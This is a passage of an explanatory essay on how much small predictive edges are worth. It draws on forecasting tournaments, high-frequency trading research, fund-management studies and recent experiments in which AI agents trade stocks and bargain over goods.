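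But a contest of about fifty questions leaves plenty of room for luck. An AI system from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring Cup but was about 40th partway through the summer Cup. At that point, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the summer top ten, according to Astral Codex Ten. The Cup is also open to anyone, so it doesn't necessarily attract the world's best forecasters.

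A third source supports the same conclusion but has drawn more criticism. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed in *Not So Fast*. It argued that an AI system tied to market prices will change its forecasts whenever the market moves, while superforecasters can ignore news that does not matter. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, and it admits its own comparisons involve few cases.

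*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets, where forecasters receive the current market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than they would have done by copying that price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did better, although one AI system and the median superforecaster came close. The correction is necessary because, among so many forecasters, some could beat the price by luck, but it also makes a real edge harder to detect. With a standard correction for 527 tests, a forecaster who is right 51% of the time would need about 38,000 trials to stand out from chance, compared with 10,000 without the correction.

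The 2026 results bring AI up to roughly the level at which Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to stop. Clearly exceeding that level would refute their prediction, but the results do not show AI doing so. AI and humans would score equally if AI had reached its limit, or if it were still improving and happened to be passing the human level. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show which is true. The tournaments also cover many subjects besides geopolitics, and the Cup's questions reach only about four months ahead. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that experts still considered AI weaker than superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

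Speed changes outcomes even when accuracy is equal. A prediction from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI prediction costs a few dollars and takes minutes, so an AI system can use the same small edge on far more questions. A forecaster who works with Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

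One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it is the kind of extreme result Denrell and Fang warn about. He may well be skilled, but his profit is weaker evidence of skill than a long record of ordinary forecasts would be.

### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion concerns getting people to act "against their own self-interest". Narayanan and Kapoor object that earlier tests asked people only whether they believed a claim, or asked for small sacrifices such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity without any pressure, so these tests are weak evidence of whether an AI system could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

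If an AI system raised several times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did, it would be hard to argue that human persuaders in general are close to a limit. The narrower prediction would still be open, because many donors are glad to give. Testing it directly would mean persuading people to do something they later regret, and few ethics committees would allow an experiment that caused serious harm.

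## How much is a tiny edge worth in financial trading?

A trader's speed is easier to measure than a fund manager's skill, which can take decades to distinguish from luck. Electronic exchanges record when each order arrives to within a fraction of a millionth of a second, so researchers who obtain these records can see how far ahead the fastest trader's order was and how much money that lead was worth.

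### One stale quote and two firms

A market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell a share throughout the day and earns the small difference between its two prices. Suppose one offers to sell 1,000 shares of a London company at £10.01. Then the price of a related asset, such as a stock index future in Chicago, jumps, and every professional trader's computer calculates that the share is now worth £10.03. For a moment, the offer at £10.01 is out of date, or *stale*.

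The market maker sends the exchange a message to cancel its offer, while a rival sends an order to buy the 1,000 shares at £10.01. The exchange handles messages about each share one at a time, in order of arrival, so being a millionth of a second ahead is worth as much as being a full second ahead. If the rival's order arrives first, the rival gains two pence a share, or £20, and the market maker loses £20. If the cancellation arrives first, neither firm gains or loses.

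This is called *latency arbitrage*, after the delay, or latency, between an event and a trader's response. Unlike an insider, the rival knows nothing that the market maker doesn't. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) showed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that such profits would exist even if all firms saw the news simultaneously and used identical equipment, because an exchange that handles messages one at a time must process one firm's message first.

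### Half a price step, 71,000 times a day

For a long time nobody could measure how common these races were, because ordinary market data show only trades and standing offers and leave out orders that arrive too late to change either. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other, including the notices telling traders that they were too late. The British financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the 2.2 billion messages, which cover the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

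The researchers counted an event as a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second could not be a response to the first, a window that averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have been close enough together to look like a race. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The races in each company's shares took up a total of about 0.04 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the trading volume.

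The average race was worth only about half a *tick*, the smallest amount a price can change by. The table shows how these small sums add up.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Average profit from one race | £1.85 |
| Races a day in all 350 shares | 71,500 |
| Profit a day on the London Stock Exchange | £132,000 |
| Profit a year on all British share markets | about £60 million |
| Profit a year on share markets worldwide, 2018 | $4.8 billion |

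The first three rows come directly from the messages. Aquilina and colleagues calculated the last two by dividing the profits by the value of all trading in their data, which gave 0.42 *basis points* (hundredths of a percent), and applying that rate to trading elsewhere. The worldwide figure assumes that other markets resemble London. American shares trade on 16 exchanges and dozens of other venues, so the same share can have a stale price in more places. The worldwide figure also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race.

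The winner lost money in 29% of races, measured at the market price ten seconds later. In the most profitable 1% of races to trade shares in the largest companies, the winner made more than £45 per race.

### Six firms win, and the same six lose

Six firms together won 82% of the races in the largest companies' shares and came second in about 85%. The most successful firm won 21% of races and came second in another 18%, so it won only about 54% of the races in which it finished in the top two. The next firm won 18% and came second in 27%. The leading firms were therefore fairly evenly matched, and the large gap in outcomes was between them and everyone else.

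In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because a random delay inside the exchange's computers let a later one overtake it. Such delays limit how much a firm can gain from being even faster.

Much of the leading firms' profit came from slower traders. Firms outside the top six posted 58% of the offers that racers accepted, but made only about 20% of the acceptances. Someone accepted the stale offer in about 90% of races, and its owner cancelled it first in only 10%.

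Evidence from Sweden suggests that speed relative to competitors matters more than speed itself. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2019), Baron, Brogaard and colleagues found that differences in relative speed accounted for large differences in trading performance. Firms that rose in the speed ranking after upgrading their equipment at the exchange then performed better. The study does not show how much of their profit came from latency arbitrage, and speed also helps market makers control their risks.

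### Why faster computers do not end the race

If every firm halves its reaction time, the firms still finish in the same order and the fastest still takes the profit. Budish and colleagues saw this in the prices of two investments that track the same American stock index, a future in Chicago and a fund in New York. Between 2005 and 2011, the time that a typical gap between the two prices lasted fell from 97 thousandths of a second to 7, but the typical profit from each gap hardly changed. They estimated that trading on these gaps was worth about $75 million a year.

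The constant prize encourages firms to keep spending. Suppose races in a market are worth $60 million a year and a firm needs $10 million of equipment and staff to compete. If each competitor is equally likely to win, new firms will enter until there are six. Each then earns $10 million, which just covers its costs. If one of them finds a way to be a microsecond faster every time, it can take nearly the whole $60 million until the others catch up. All six would save money if they agreed to use slower equipment, but each would then have a strong reason to break the agreement.

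Budish and colleagues proposed to replace continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. This would weaken the advantage of speed in two ways:

- **Small leads would rarely matter.** A firm that reacts 10 microseconds faster than a rival benefits only if the news arrives so late in the interval that the firm can respond before the auction and the rival can't. With auctions every tenth of a second, this happens for one piece of news in 10,000.
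- **Traders would compete on price.** If several firms see that the share offered at £10.01 is worth £10.03, their orders all enter the same auction. Each will bid a little more than the others until the price is close to £10.03, so the market maker with the stale offer loses almost nothing.

Market makers would no longer need to charge other investors for the risk of losing races. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that this would cut investors' trading costs in London by about 17%, from an average of just over three basis points.

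### Three billionths of a second

Some of the competition has since moved from microseconds to nanoseconds, which are a thousand times shorter. *Insights into trading system dynamics*, a presentation by Deutsche Börse, which runs the derivatives exchange Eurex, explains one technique. Switches in the exchange's network start forwarding a message as soon as its first bytes arrive, so those bytes reserve a place in the queue. A trader can therefore start sending an order before she knows whether she wants it, and add the price and quantity up to 100 nanoseconds later. Since July 2020 Eurex has given traders addresses for messages that its network will discard.

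The French trading firm Mosaic Finance claims that some competitors go further by sending millions of malformed message fragments a second, which Eurex's monitoring does not count. According to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates*, Mosaic tried the technique over ten trading sessions in 2024. A gain of 3.2 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel about a metre, raised the share of races in German stock index futures in which it came first from 7% to 28%. Mosaic puts the lost revenue at €75 million a year. Eurex says that traders may send orders speculatively within its limits and that it has found no abuse. A German court dismissed Mosaic's case without ruling on the allegations, because the firm had no right to bring it.

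If the result is right, an advantage of three billionths of a second quadrupled a firm's chance of being first. But Mosaic has a financial interest in the dispute, ten sessions is a short test, and a firm can be first without making a profit. Four evenly matched firms would each be first 25% of the time. If rivals were already using the technique, as Mosaic alleges, the test may show how much a firm loses by falling behind rather than how much it gains by being ahead.

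In April 2026 Eurex began counting a wider range of messages towards its limit of 30,000 a second on each connection. Market participants told Global Trading that this amounts to a ban on the technique, but Eurex says it does not prohibit speculative orders. Exchanges in New York and Hong Kong have also acted against the technique. Cboe, an American exchange company, tried to do the same, but the US securities regulator suspended its rule in March 2026, Global Trading reported.

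Exchanges earn money from the race too. In *Déjà Queue*, the consultancy Celent says that an order connection to Eurex costs €72,000 a year and that the disputed technique requires three times as many connections as normal. Mosaic suggests that this income gave Eurex a reason to tolerate the practice, though that is only its theory.

### Being right 50.75% of the time

Other traders make money by predicting prices over longer periods. The best-known example is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American firm that trades with statistical models. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports that from 1988 to 2018 the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after. He also quotes Robert Mercer, a former head of the firm, as saying that it was right 50.75% of the time, which was enough to make billions.

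The figure is weak evidence of how accurate Medallion's forecasts are. It comes from a remark in a book, and no published trading record supports it. Mercer did not say which trades he was counting or how he decided that one was right. A success rate also leaves out the size of the gains and losses. A trader who is right 40% of the time still makes money if her average gain is twice her average loss.

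Even if the figure is exact, it does not tell us whether the trades are profitable. If prices typically move by 1% for or against the trader, her average profit before costs is

(0.5075 − 0.4925) × 1% = 0.015%,

or 1.5 basis points. At the average London trading cost of just over three basis points, she would lose money as soon as she opened the position, and she would usually have to pay again to close it. Prices would have to move by more than 2% on a typical trade to cover even the first payment. If she could trade for half a basis point each way, she would keep a third of the 1.5 points as profit. Renaissance's ability to trade cheaply may therefore have mattered as much as its forecasts.

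The chief executive of the trading firm Virtu reported similar odds in 2014, saying that 51% to 52% of its trades made money, as Aquilina and colleagues note. According to its IPO prospectus, Virtu had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. If gains and losses were equal in size, 6,000 to 25,000 independent trades a day would make losing days that rare. This is the effect of breadth in Grinold's law. A firm that trades thousands of shares and other assets around the world can find that many opportunities.

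### What trading firms earn

Jane Street, a trading firm and market maker, had $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, more than Goldman Sachs or JPMorgan Chase (Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month*, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, it made a profit of $10.3 billion on revenue of $16.1 billion (IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*).

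These sums include gains on long-term investments, such as stakes in the AI company Anthropic and the computing provider CoreWeave, as well as profits from tiny edges on large numbers of trades. In July 2026 the firm lost about $15 billion, its first monthly loss in about a decade, partly through its investment in a hedge fund that had bet on AI companies and partly on Asian shares. Revenue for the year so far was still above $40 billion, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg.

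After the loss, a partner at Jane Street wrote to colleagues that the firm's short-term trading seemed more profitable than ever. This fits the idea that small edges are reliable when a firm can use them thousands of times a day, whereas a few large investments can go wrong together. But Jane Street does not publish how much it earns from each kind of trading, so we cannot tell from its revenue how much a given edge is worth. Latency arbitrage in shares probably accounts for only a small part of that revenue, because it was worth an estimated $5 billion or so to all firms worldwide in 2018.

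### Why a good trader cannot just trade more

A trader who buys a large number of shares pushes up the price she has to pay. In *Anomalous Price Impact and the Critical Nature of Liquidity in Financial Markets* (2011), Tóth and colleagues present evidence that this effect grows roughly with the square root of order size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far.

Let e be the profit a trader expects per dollar before costs, and let c√Q be the cost per dollar of an order of size Q. Her total profit is

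Q · (e − c√Q).

The trader's profit is highest when the cost equals two thirds of her edge, where it reaches 4e³/(27c²). The table gives three examples for a share in which a $1 million order costs 0.1%.

| Expected profit before costs | Best size of order | Cost | Profit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.150% | $1.00 million | 0.10% | $500 |
| 0.165% | $1.21 million | 0.11% | $666 |
| 0.300% | $4.00 million | 0.20% | $4,000 |

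A forecast that is 10% more valuable earns 33% more, and one that is twice as valuable earns eight times as much, because a better forecaster can place larger orders before the added trading costs exceed the added gains. But extra capital does not help a forecaster whose orders are already the most profitable size. If the trader in the first row orders $2.25 million of shares instead of $1 million, she makes no profit.

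For the same reason, Medallion could not keep reinvesting its gains. At a steady 39% a year, $100 million would have grown to about $2.7 trillion over the 31 years Zuckerman describes, but the fund's total trading profits over that period were a little over $100 billion. Renaissance closed the fund to outside investors, kept it at around $10 billion for many years and regularly paid out profits. Kelly's formula assumes that gains are reinvested, so it describes such a fund only while it is small.

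### How investors' money uses up an edge

Most fund managers accept more money than Renaissance does. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), Berk and Green explain why investors in a skilled manager's fund may then do no better than the market. Investors move money into funds that have done well. As a fund grows, trading becomes more expensive and the manager runs out of good ideas, so returns fall. Investors stop adding money once they no longer expect the fund to beat the market after fees and costs.

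For example, suppose a manager's choices would beat the market by 3% a year if trading were free, and that each billion dollars in the fund reduces this by one percentage point. If she charges a fee of 1.5%, investors expect to beat the market until the fund reaches $1.5 billion. At that size, trading costs and fees take the entire 3%. A manager with a 4% advantage who charges 2% attracts $2 billion, but her investors do no better than the first manager's.

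| Advantage before costs | Best fee | Size of fund | Manager's income | Investors' expected gain over the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% | $1.5 billion | $22.5 million | 0 |
| 4% | 2% | $2 billion | $40 million | 0 |

With these costs, a manager's best possible income grows with the square of her advantage, so the better manager, whose advantage is one third larger, earns 78% more. Someone who looked only at the investors' returns would conclude that the two managers were equally good and that neither had any skill.

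This makes the usual test of skill hard to interpret. Researchers look for *alpha*, the part of a fund's return that exposure to the market and to common investment styles does not explain. If investors' alpha is zero, the manager may have no skill, or she may have collected its full value in fees. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2015) therefore measured skill by the money a fund takes from the market before fees. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between funds lasted up to ten years.

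The theory requires investors to recognise skill and respond to it. But luck can hide differences in skill for many years, so some money will go to managers who were merely lucky.

### What happens when others find the same signal

A trader can also lose her advantage because other people learn what she knows. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 characteristics that academic studies had found to predict which shares would do well. It compared the returns from trading on each one during the period the original study covered, between then and publication, and after publication.

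Returns were 26% lower after the period covered by the original study and 58% lower after publication. A signal that earned 10% a year during that period would then have earned 7.4% until publication and 4.2% afterwards. The first decline occurred before most investors could have read the study. McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on the effect of *data mining*, in which researchers test many patterns and report some that worked only by chance. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published result.

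The signals did not disappear entirely, and they held up better in shares that were risky or expensive to trade. Known patterns are hardest to exploit in these shares, so part of the remaining return may be impossible for anyone to capture. The study covers only published signals. A firm that keeps its methods secret may keep its edge for longer, which is one reason trading firms guard their code and restrict where departing employees may work. But competitors can discover the same pattern on their own.

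### Skilled fund managers and day traders

Traders as a group cannot beat the market, because together they own it. One investor's gain relative to the market is another's loss. After fees and trading costs, the average active investor earns less than the market, though some may still be skilled.

In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) used simulated funds to test whether good records came from luck or skill. They subtracted each American share fund's alpha from its monthly returns, which created a set of funds with no skill but realistic luck. They then drew months at random thousands of times to see how good the best records would look by chance. Few real funds had records that suggested enough skill to cover their costs. But when Fama and French added the funds' expenses back to their returns, they found signs of skill among the best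 funds and of poor judgement among the worst.

Both this result and Berk and van Binsbergen's suggest that some managers have an edge. They differ mainly in what they measure. The return after fees, which matters to an investor choosing a fund, is rarely above the market's, but a manager can earn a large income even if her investors gain nothing.

Day traders, who buy and sell within the same day, can differ widely in skill, but few profit from it. *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) ranked Taiwanese day traders by their results in one year and followed them through the next, so that they weren't judged by the same results used to rank them. The 500 best went on to earn 0.61% a day before fees and 0.38% after them, so fees took more than a third of their profits. The worst-ranked traders lost money even before fees. Fewer than 1% of all day traders could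 reliably make a profit after fees.

Practice does not seem to help most of the others. In *Day Trading for a Living?* (2020), Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti followed people who began day trading Brazilian stock index futures between 2013 and 2015. Among those who persisted for more than 300 days, 97% lost money and only 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage.

### Private profit and social value

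A trader's profit from an edge is a poor measure of how useful the edge is to other people. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this point in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). Someone who learns a fact shortly before everyone else can make a fortune by trading on it, even if nobody does anything else differently because it came out earlier.

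Latency arbitrage is close to that extreme. The winner of a race corrects a price a few microseconds before the next firm would have, and no company or saver makes a better decision as a result. The winner's profit is mostly a transfer from the owner of the stale offer, who passes the expected cost on to other investors. Firms use microwave links, special computer chips and skilled engineers to win these races, and society loses what those resources could have produced elsewhere.

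Fast trading as a whole has some value. Electronic markets have made trading much cheaper than it was on trading floors, although most of the improvement came before traders were competing over millionths of a second. Forecasts can also be useful if they bring prices closer to what companies are worth, since prices influence which companies can raise money and how managers invest it. A trader who uncovers a fraud months before anyone else may save other investors from putting money into it. Her profit depends on how many shares she can trade before the price falls, which may have little to do with how much money she saves them.

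Most people would hardly notice the cost of latency arbitrage. At the rate Aquilina and colleagues found in London, it comes to about 42 pence on a £10,000 trade. The few firms that collect this money, and the exchanges that sell them faster connections, have much more reason to defend the current rules than any individual investor has to change them.

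## Do more capable AI agents earn more when they trade and bargain?

Researchers can use AI agents (programs that repeatedly ask a language model what to do and carry out its answer) to come close to rerunning a trader's year with someone slightly more skilled, which is impossible with human traders. They give the same account, prices and instructions first to one model and then to another. Such experiments have so far found no measurable extra profit for stronger models in trading, but stronger models have often got better prices when bargaining, usually when the gap in capability was large.

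### Six models in three stock markets

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had AI agents trade in replays of three periods of the American stock market. An S&P 500 index fund rose 12.1% between January and November 2026, lost 18.6% in 2022, and gained 17.2% in 2020 despite that year's crash. Each agent started with $100,000 and could hold up to ten of 56 large companies. After every fifth trading day, it received prices, indicators and recent headlines, and replied with its orders. The simulation filled the orders at the next morning's opening price and charged at least 0.05% per trade.

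Six small and mid-size models completed 91 runs. Some runs showed the companies' real names and others replaced them with codes. To separate stock picking from simply owning stocks, Wang fitted each run's daily returns to the equation

return above cash = α + b₁ · market + b₂ · size + b₃ · growth + b₄ · momentum + noise.

The last three factors are investment styles: small companies against large ones, growth stocks against the whole market, and recent winners against recent losers. The coefficients b₁ to b₄ measure the agent's exposure to each factor, and α is its alpha. An agent that keeps half its money in the market and half in cash gets about half of the market's gain or loss, which requires no skill.

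Alpha was not statistically significant in any of the 91 runs. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return, with gains and losses both counted by their absolute size. For example, if exposure added seven points and alpha subtracted two, exposure's share would be seven ninths, or 78%. The table shows average results for the runs with hidden names.

| Model | Runs per period | Return in 2026 | Return in 2022 | Return in 2020 | Alpha per year in 2026, 2022 and 2020 |
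|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% | 1.8%, −0.5%, 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% | 3.5%, −3.0%, −8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% | −1.2%, −1.0%, −2.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% | −1.6%, −8.9%, −9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% | −3.2%, 0.0%, −2.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% | −8.7%, 2.7%, 7.7% |

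Luck could explain the gap between the best and worst models' returns in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-size commercial model, came first, and Llama 3.2 3B, by far the smallest model, came last, 8.7 points behind. But two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed (a number that determined the codes in the runs with hidden names) ended 5.2 points apart on average. If variation of that size follows a bell curve and applies equally to all six models, luck alone would produce a gap of about nine points between the best and worst averages of six equally good models, because three of them ran only once. Llama also had the highest alpha in both 2022 and 2020. It made between 1 and 20 decisions per run and usually just bought one stock and kept it.

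A single run of about a year is a weak test, since its alpha would have to reach roughly 14% a year to stand out from chance. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year (95% confidence interval −4.7% to 0.1%), so these agents as a group almost certainly had no valuable skill at picking stocks. A simple rule of buying stocks in a rising trend made 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than any of the agents.

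### Could the agents have had a tiny edge?

Wang also examined the 9,101 individual purchases and sales. The average decision lost 0.10% relative to the market over the following five trading days, with a confidence interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. Wang then compared each decision with the same decision made on random stocks from the same industry on the same day. The agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 would mean no skill.

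These results do not rule out an edge as small as those in the previous section. If shares typically move 3% relative to the market in five days, a trader who is right 51% of the time gains 0.06% per decision on average. That gain is within the interval, but it is smaller than the cost of buying and later selling, which is at least 0.10% in this simulation.

The headlines didn't give the agents an edge either. The five models that traded regularly all preferred stocks with good news, but good news did not predict the following week's returns. Other traders had already moved the price by the time the agents could act on a headline. Two of the models also traded without headlines, and then with headlines about other companies. Neither change measurably lowered their returns.

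Using a language model only to score headlines gave a more promising result. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores for the tone of the news had a correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns, compared with 0.005 for a method that counts positive and negative words. In Grinold's terms, 0.021 is about the skill of a forecaster who is right 51% of the time. But a trader using the scores would have had to replace 82% of the best-scoring stocks each day, and would have made money only if each trade cost less than 2.7 basis points, which is slightly below the average cost Aquilina and colleagues found in London.

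### Why a stronger model can look like a better trader

Tests on past data can also show an edge that never existed. One common mistake is to match news to prices by date alone. If a company reports good results at 4:05 p.m., the simulation lets a trader buy at that day's 4:00 p.m. closing price, before the news came out. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 32 basis points per trade when news was matched by date, but lost 6.7 basis points when the test used actual publication times and the next available price.

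Memory could favour capable models in particular, because they may already know what happened in the test period. Wang asked four models how individual stocks had moved in 2022, without showing them any data. The correlation between their answers and the actual movements was 0.69 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for Llama. Showing GPT-5.6 Luna the companies' names did not improve its forecasts, so memory seems to have had little effect on the results here. In another test, though, better recall could easily be mistaken for better forecasting.

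Many published successes don't rule out such errors. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies, mostly of systems whose developers had reported promising returns. None fully documented when information became available, what the model might remember, how the researchers chose the assets and settings, or what trading would cost. Of the 16 studies to which the question of memory applied, 11 did not address it. The reviewers chose the studies to cover different designs, so the sample is not representative, and poor reporting does not prove that a result is wrong. But in one attempt to reproduce a well-known system, trading costs alone reduced its Sharpe ratio (return above cash divided by the standard deviation of returns) from 0.43 to 0.22.

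### Stronger models in live markets

A live test avoids both problems because the outcomes don't exist yet to be remembered or leaked. But it provides only one sample from one market, usually over a short period.

In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models simulated money to trade cryptocurrencies and American stocks for 30 days in April and May 2026. The models made trading decisions every four hours, and the researchers scored how well they used tools, memory, trading rules and teams of other agents. Among the agents that specialised in using tools, pairs of models swapped places 21 times in the ranking by return but never in the ranking by tool use. Grok 4.20 had the highest return in that group and the lowest score for tool use. In the group with trading rules, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both gained about 5.7%, although DeepSeek followed the rules considerably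 better.

The steady rankings show that the models differed in how they worked, but not that the scores measure anything that ought to make money. An agent can choose its tools well, gather accurate evidence and still learn only what the market price already reflects.

In an earlier contest, the models with better test scores did worse. Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, let several models trade American stocks with $10,000 of simulated money for seven weeks from November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 on a combination of general tests. Claude gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%, while the S&P 500 rose 4.3% and DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%. Jiang and colleagues concluded that Claude and GPT-5 repeated the market's consensus and sold too early. That may be right, but they reached this explanation after the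 fact, from one short contest. They also did not separate skill at picking stocks from exposure to risk, so an agent that happened to hold volatile stocks before a rally would appear equally skilled.

### Thousands of agents with the same model

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two live systems that their own company ran. On the first, 3,505 customers funded agents that traded 12 speculative cryptocurrencies for three weeks. All the agents used the same model, so the results can't show whether a better one would have earned more, but they do show how much other factors matter. Only 16% of the accounts made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3%, which would more than cancel any edge of the size discussed so far.

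The second system let users' agents trade contracts on the prices of cryptocurrencies and other assets, mostly with simulated money. The agents made a profit on 41% of their completed trades in a four-day period, against 50% for a comparable group of human customers of the same exchange. A slider that users set in advance largely determined how much the agents borrowed, and they borrowed just as much for volatile assets as for stable ones. A fixed rule for when to sell would have improved the average result by 39 basis points per position, but the agents would still have lost money.

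Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from the second system with three leading models. On average, each model's choices fell short of the best available result by between 263.3 and 264.4 basis points, and the differences between models were far too small to distinguish from chance. The replay cost $8.25 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and $204 with Claude Fable 5. Claude changed its choice in 35% of repeated situations, compared with 90% to 95% for the two Qwen models, but its more consistent choices were no more profitable.

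The replay covered only seven days, and the company has a reason to favour the cheaper model it already uses. But it sells trading agents, so it has little to gain from reporting that they lose money. Luck also affected the results. In the company's records, moving an otherwise identical agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21 in one case, and a gain of $17 into a loss of $38 in another.

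### What professional funds could add

A professional fund can give a model advantages these agents lacked, such as private data, cheaper trading or faster news. In Wang's data for ten heavily reported companies in 2026, earnings news moved prices by an average of 0.40% relative to the market within about an hour. Any later movement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A fund that reads a report within seconds could in principle profit from part of the first movement, but it would be competing with other fast firms.

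If a fund that uses generative AI beats one that doesn't, the model may explain little of the difference. Funds that adopt AI first may also have better data, more engineers and lower costs, and may already have been ahead. A better test would randomly assign a stronger or a weaker model to similar teams within one firm and compare the quality of the teams' forecasts. Even then, returns to the fund's investors would be a poor measure of the model's effect, because a successful fund attracts money until its advantage disappears.

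### Bargaining over a broken bicycle

A bargaining agent's advantage shows up in the agreed price. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget, let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. An AI model first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

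Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants carried out the deals from only one market, an all-Opus one in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

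| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 38% |

The average price in all four markets was $20.05, so the stronger model got about 13% more when it sold and paid about 12% less when it bought. Some individual differences were much larger. For example, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

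Opus and Haiku were at opposite ends of Anthropic's range, so these gains, though worth having, don't show that a small edge has a large effect. If the benefit grew in proportion to the gap in capability, a model a tenth as far ahead would gain about 27 cents on the average sale. The experiment compared only two models, so it can't show whether the benefit grows this way. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may also be somewhat too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals. Anthropic also sells both models and benefits if customers believe the expensive one pays for itself.

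### Did the losing side notice?

Participants rated deals by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

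The fairness ratings support that conclusion better than the ranking does. Of the 28 people, 17 (61%) preferred the stronger model's results, but a 61% majority would be two standard errors from an even split only in a sample of about 87. Someone selling an old lamp for the first time is also unlikely to notice that she received $2.68 less for it, though a company that sells thousands of similar lamps would see the difference in its accounts.

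### How a moderate price advantage becomes a large profit

A moderate difference in price can greatly change a business's profit. Suppose a shop pays $80 for a product and lists it at $100. If the agent selling it gives in at $82, the shop earns $2, but if the agent holds out for $95, the shop earns $15. The second price is 16% higher, and the profit is 7.5 times as large.

Something similar seems to have happened in an experiment with older models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of cars, electronics and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other. GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5 when selling the same products, and DeepSeek-R1 earned 12 times as much. GPT-3.5 closed many deals, but at prices close to cost. The ratios are large partly because GPT-3.5 earned so little, and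 they would have been much smaller if it had kept a reasonable margin.

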